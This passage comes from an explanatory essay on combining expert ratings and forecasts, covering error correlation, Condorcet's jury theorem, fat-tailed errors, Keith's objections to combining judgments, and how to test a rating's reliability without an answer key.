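| Correlation between errors | 5 assessors | 10 assessors | 100 assessors | No limit on numbers |
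|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.58 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last two rows come from real forecasters. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) used the Philadelphia survey from 1968 to 2023 to estimate the correlation between forecasters' errors. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated it at 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Compared with relying on one forecaster, averaging five cut the squared error by 16 per cent for growth and 34 per cent for inflation, and averaging 15 cut it by 18 and 39 per cent. Adding an eleventh member to a panel brings less than 2 per cent of the improvement that adding the second brought.

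Real forecasters don't all correlate equally, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still gives the exact average over all possible groups of a given size if *s*² is the average variance and *r* is the average covariance divided by *s*². A particular group of five can do much better or worse than that average. Diebold and colleagues conclude that five to ten "representative" forecasters are enough for most of the benefit, but an open platform can't assume that its first five volunteers are representative.

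Experts on the same specialist panel also share many of their errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels with a total of 698 experts, who gave ranges for questions with known answers. For any two experts, the positions of the true answers within their distributions had an average correlation of 0.39. If the same figure applies to the errors in their ratings, a typical panel of 17 is equivalent to between two and three independent experts.

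Shared error also doesn't show up in the spread of the ratings, which comes only from errors that assessors don't share. A project that estimates its uncertainty from that spread in the usual way will therefore greatly underestimate it. With 100 assessors and *r* = 0.3, the usual calculation gives a standard error of about 0.08*s*, but the mean's typical error is actually 0.55*s*, more than six times as large. A bias that everyone has on every question, such as always guessing too low, adds further error that more assessors can't reduce.

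### The jury theorem

For questions with two possible answers, the usual argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that

- one of the two answers is correct
- each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it
- the voters are independent, so that once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's choice gives no information about another's
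- *p* is greater than one half.

Suppose raters choose independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and each has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is above one half, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it approaches 0 instead.

| Voters | Majority correct if *p* = 0.6 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.4 |
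|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes the theorem as resting on "a knife's edge", because a small change in *p* turns near certainty of being right into near certainty of being wrong. Experts can easily be below one half on a particular item without being below it in general. A misleading question is enough to cause this, as with the people who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania. Even when every condition holds, a panel of five gains fairly little.

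Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, points out that voters are seldom independent or equally competent. Unequal competence is the easier problem. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, five experts have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 of being right, and a simple majority is right 82 per cent of the time. The best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. This gives the last expert more weight than the other four together, so the panel's decision always matches that expert's vote and is right 90 per cent of the time.

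The weights don't need to be precise. If an editor who is right only 60 per cent of the time judges each expert by how often the two of them agree, the editor will underestimate everyone, putting the best expert's competence at 0.58 instead of 0.9. But the weights are still in the right order, and the panel is right 89.8 per cent of the time. On an open platform, a mediocre editor might therefore be nearly as useful as a perfect one, provided that all the errors, including the editor's, are independent.

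A lack of independence is harder to fix. If every assessor relies on the same human rights report, and that report is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time whether there are five assessors or 500. The theorem also doesn't apply if there isn't one correct answer. When assessors have different defensible thresholds for "frequent" killings, a large majority shows only which threshold is more popular.

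### When a crowd beats one of its members

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, drop most of these assumptions. They call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than a member picked at random, where some members may be more likely to be picked than others. For a quantity with a fixed true value, such as the length of a paper strip, the condition is

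(bias of the combined judgment)² + its variance ≤ the expected value, for the member picked, of (bias² + variance).

The variance on the left includes the covariances between members, so shared errors make the condition harder to meet. (For quantities that vary, such as inflation, the full version also rewards members whose judgments go up and down with the truth.)

If every member is equally likely to be picked, a plain average always meets the condition, by the same reasoning as in the diversity identity. The average can fail the condition if the organisers are good at picking. Suppose four of five assessors rate everything one grade too high on average and the fifth is unbiased. Their random errors are independent, each with a variance of 0.5. The average of all five has a bias of 0.8 and a variance of 0.1, so its expected squared error is 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74. The expected squared error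 is 0.5 for the unbiased assessor and 1.5 for each of the others. Picking one person therefore beats averaging all five only if the organisers have more than a 76 per cent chance of picking the unbiased assessor.

Even then, they shouldn't rely on that person alone. If they are 80 per cent sure they have identified the right person, they can give that assessor 80 per cent of the weight and the others 5 per cent each. If they are right, the expected squared error falls to about 0.37, lower than that person's own error, because the random errors partly cancel. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that some weighting of this kind always makes a crowd wise, and that combining is almost always better than choosing the best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty.

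They also found that a crowd does best when its members' errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one member tends to be too high when another is too low. Adding a weaker assessor who thinks differently can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose a platform has one assessor with an error variance of 1. If it adds an equally good assessor whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8, the average of their ratings has an error variance of 0.90. If it instead adds an assessor whose errors are independent but typically one and a half times as large, the variance is 0.81.

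This is a good reason to invite members and critics of a movement as well as scholars, as the 2026 call for entries on new religions did. If members rate their movement one point too favourably and critics one point too harshly, an equal mix has no bias. But nine members and one critic would produce a favourable bias of 0.8 points, and on an open website nobody controls how many of each turn up.

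Relying on volunteers can also make ratings less independent, since people often join through a colleague and may have read an earlier answer before giving their own. Volunteers could be more or less competent than other raters, depending on whether they join because they know the subject or because they are partisan. If different people rate each country, some of the difference between two countries' averages will come from differences between the volunteers.

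A crowd that is wise in this sense can still be wrong. In a 2011 study, Joseph Simmons and colleagues gave sports bettors information that biased their predictions. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the study and found that the crowd still did better than its members but was "not particularly accurate".

### Errors too large to average away

All this assumes that errors have a definite variance. For some kinds of expert forecast, Roger Cooke doubts it.

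Suppose a computer draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and replaces each with 1 divided by that number, so that 0.1 becomes 10. On average, one result in ten is above 10, one in a hundred is above 100 and one in a thousand is above 1,000. A thousand draws typically include one result of about 1,000, which alone raises the average by 1. More draws bring in still larger values, so the average never settles. Distributions with so many extreme values are called *fat-tailed*.

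Cooke looked for this pattern in 10,189 forecasts from the 40 expert panels. The experts' best guesses were off by very different factors, and the average percentage error keeps jumping as more forecasts are included. Averaging the best guesses within each panel gave a mean error of about 23,000 times the true value, almost exactly as bad as picking an expert at random. Averaging reduces percentage errors only when some guesses are too high and others too low, and it can do little about one enormous overestimate.

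Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that nobody should combine experts' single-number estimates, whatever the formula, and that larger or more diverse panels make the result worse. Larger and more diverse panels are better calibrated when the experts give probability distributions instead.

The figure of 23,000 shouldn't be too alarming, because a single question could account for it. The true answer to that question was tiny, and the averaged forecast was too high by a factor of about a hundred million. Cooke repeated the analysis without the questions whose answers were below 0.1, and the average error still kept growing. But the analysis pools errors from questions on subjects as different as volcanoes and carbon emissions. It shows that some questions produce gigantic errors, but it doesn't show that the next expert's guess about a given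 question is likely to be gigantic. Each panel was too small to test this on its own. Cooke's evidence that larger panels did worse is a weak correlation, and the larger panels may have had harder questions.

*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* supports a milder version of the claim. It measures how often one person's judgment is far from the consensus, using 73 datasets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts. Large disagreements were much more common than a bell curve would predict. Most datasets fitted curves between a bell curve and one slightly more extreme than the *double exponential*. On a double exponential, about 1 error in 290 is more than four standard deviations from the centre, compared with 1 in 16,000 on a bell curve. Averages still converge with errors like these, though more slowly. The paper recommends a simple compromise between the mean and the median.

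What follows for a project depends on the kind of answer it collects.

Medians of single-number estimates settle even when means don't. Half of the computer's draws are above 2 and half are below, so the median of a thousand draws will nearly always be between 1.85 and 2.15. Fat tails alone therefore can't fully justify Cooke's advice against every formula. But a median settles on what the middle person believes, which doesn't help if most people share the same mistake.

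*Bounded grades* can't have fat tails. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, no assessor can be off by more than four grades, and in a panel of 100, one extreme answer moves the mean by at most 0.04. The average will settle as more assessors join, but it can settle on the wrong value, or between two groups who mean different things by their grades.

A linear pool limits the effect of one extreme forecast because it averages probabilities, which are bounded, whereas odds are not. If four forecasters say 50 per cent and a fifth says one in a million, the linear pool gives 40 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 6 per cent. A project that uses the geometric mean should check whether anyone has grounds for such an extreme answer.

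For unbounded quantities, Cooke's practical advice is sound. In the 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed earlier, averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Taking the median of their pooled distributions instead gave a mean error of 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with track-record weights. A few very large errors dominate those figures, and the gain on a typical question was only about a third, but a decision maker may care most about avoiding those few errors.

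In a note published in the same journal that month, Robert Bordley shows that fat tails can also make the midpoint of two forecasts less likely to be right than either forecast. His example uses the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with extremely fat tails. Suppose one forecaster says 0 and another says 10, and both have Cauchy errors with a typical size of 1. The truth is nearly seven times as likely to be 0 as 5, because one huge error and one small one are more likely than two moderate ones. If the errors were normally distributed, 5 would be the best guess. This is another reason, apart from any ambiguity in the question, to be wary of publishing a 3 for country C.

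### Keith's case against combining

The physicist David Keith argued that the difficulty of combining expert judgments should often stop people from trying. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, was writing about climate policy. In outline, the argument is this:

1. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right.
2. Experts may disagree because they use incompatible models of how something works, and an average of their answers may then have no meaning.
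3. An analysis usually has many users with different aims, and many of them need to see how far the experts disagree.
4. So when expert opinions are hard to combine, analysts should take this as a warning and look for a kind of analysis that doesn't need a combined opinion.

The first premise is clearly true, because the share of assessors choosing a rating on an open platform depends on who signs up. If assessors 4 and 5 each persuaded a colleague to join and give country C a 1, the share choosing 1 would rise from two fifths to four sevenths, even though nobody had learned anything new about the killings.

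The second premise applies only to some disagreements. If two economists use the same model and expect inflation of 2 and 3 per cent, they can reasonably average their forecasts to 2.5. But if one hydrologist thinks a river will break through its north bank and another thinks it will break through the south bank, averaging their predictions leaves the river in its current course, which both rule out. Pooling their probability distributions would keep both possibilities, but each model would still need a weight, and by the first premise the number of experts who favour a model isn't a good basis for its weight.

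On the third premise, Keith complained that analysts tended to work as if for "a benevolent world dictator" who would weigh all the costs and benefits of climate change. No such person exists, and real users face different problems. Suppose a charity must decide whether to move an activist out of country C. Moving would do 10 points of harm. Staying would do an expected 100 points if political killings are frequent, 5 if there are a few isolated cases, and none if there are no killings. If the charity sees only the mean rating of 2.8, which is close to "a few isolated cases", it will leave the activist there. If it sees that two competent assessors chose 1, meaning frequent killings, it can conclude that moving is right if the chance that they are correct is above 10 per cent. It doesn't have to decide whether that chance is 20 or 40 per cent. An investor with different costs would have a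 different cut-off but could use the same ratings.

The charity's calculation is the kind of analysis Keith recommends in the conclusion. It works backwards from the decision, and its result holds for any reasonable weighting of the assessors. This won't always work. If one group of experts puts a probability at 2 per cent, another puts it at 30, and the cut-off is 10, the charity has to decide whom to believe, even if it refuses to combine the forecasts.

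Some decisions also need one number immediately. An insurer has to quote a premium, and a government with one flood budget has to set the height of a wall. If analysts refuse to combine the experts' answers, the official in charge will do it anyway, perhaps by following the last expert to speak. Keith allows for such cases, saying only that the alternatives are "usually" more appropriate. His objections imply that combining is acceptable when a single decision maker has reasonably clear aims, the decision requires a calculation carried through to a final figure, and the experts share a model but disagree about quantities within it. It also helps if different formulas for combining the answers give similar results, which anyone can check by trying several.

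Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, defend combining on more modest grounds. They regard a combined distribution as, ideally, a summary of current expert opinion, and they don't think any one method is best in all circumstances. This largely answers the first premise, because a summary of opinion doesn't have to be the probability that the opinion is right. It also partly answers the third, since a combined distribution can have two peaks and show readers that the experts are split. But a summary of expert opinion requires a fair sample of experts. Without one, the platform should describe the result as a summary of its volunteers' opinions.

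### What reliability can mean without an answer key

Nobody will ever publish the true level of political killings in country C. A project can still test its combined rating in three ways, although none is as good as comparing the rating with the true level.

It can find out whether the rating would change with *different assessors*. The cheapest version is to recompute it from part of the panel. Diebold and colleagues did this on a large scale, drawing 30,000 random groups of each size from their forecasters. With five assessors there are only ten ways to choose three:

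| Country | Median from three assessors | Mean from three assessors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in seven cases, 3 in three | 3.3 to 4 |
| C | 4 in seven cases, 1 in three | 2 to 4 |

A's rating is fairly stable. C's median depends heavily on who is in the room, and anyone who uses it should know that.

Comparing subsets of the same people can't reveal a mistake they all make. Different groups of 60 São Paulo students would have given very similar estimates of the number of sweets, nearly all of them about a sixth too low. Recruiting new assessors by another route is a better test, for example scholars whom the editors don't know, or people who work in another language and read other sources. V-Dem's overlapping ratings for 1900 to 1920, which showed that its pre-1900 specialists rated generously, came close to such a test. If a new group's average is close to the old one, the rating at least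 doesn't depend on one social circle.

Agreement within a panel is much weaker evidence. In Cooke's 40 panels, two experts counted as agreeing if their 90 per cent ranges either both contained the true answer or both missed it. Experts who agreed with their colleagues tended to be the better ones if the panel as a whole was accurate, and the worse ones if it wasn't. But without knowing the true answers, the people running a project can't tell whether their panel is accurate.

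A second test is *agreement with related measures*. Ratings of political killings should roughly follow human rights groups' death counts, court records and other expert surveys, and should follow them more closely than they follow, say, national income. If they track income just as well, the assessors may be rating how respectable a country seems. Clear cases are useful too, since a method that gave Cambodia a good rating for the years of the genocide would have failed.

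Comparing the combined rating with death counts is informative only if the two could have differed. If the assessors based their grades on the same human rights reports that supply the counts, a high correlation mostly reflects the shared source. A low correlation is also hard to interpret because the counts contain errors. A government that hides its killings well will have a low count, and experts were consulted because they might detect what it had hidden.

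The third test is *predictive use*, which is whether the rating helps forecast something observable later. Good political-killings ratings should improve forecasts of how many opposition members flee the country over the following year, beyond what last year's number of refugees predicts. The 2014 NeurIPS scores did badly on this kind of test, since they had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers. Forecasts can be scored against what happens, so this test partly makes up for the lack of an answer key.

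A rating can predict an outcome for reasons other than its accuracy. If lenders use a democracy rating to decide which governments to support, a low rating may help to cause the economic crisis that follows it. Assessors who are rating a past year may also already know about the crisis, so the platform should test only ratings that it collected before the outcome.

Prediction can also help choose between two versions of a rating. The platform could rate countries once with killings by militias included and once without, then see which version better predicts who flees. If the version that includes them predicts better, the charity should use it when deciding whether to move its activist. Assessors 1, 2 and 3 could accept that result and still hold that a killing is political only if the state is behind it.
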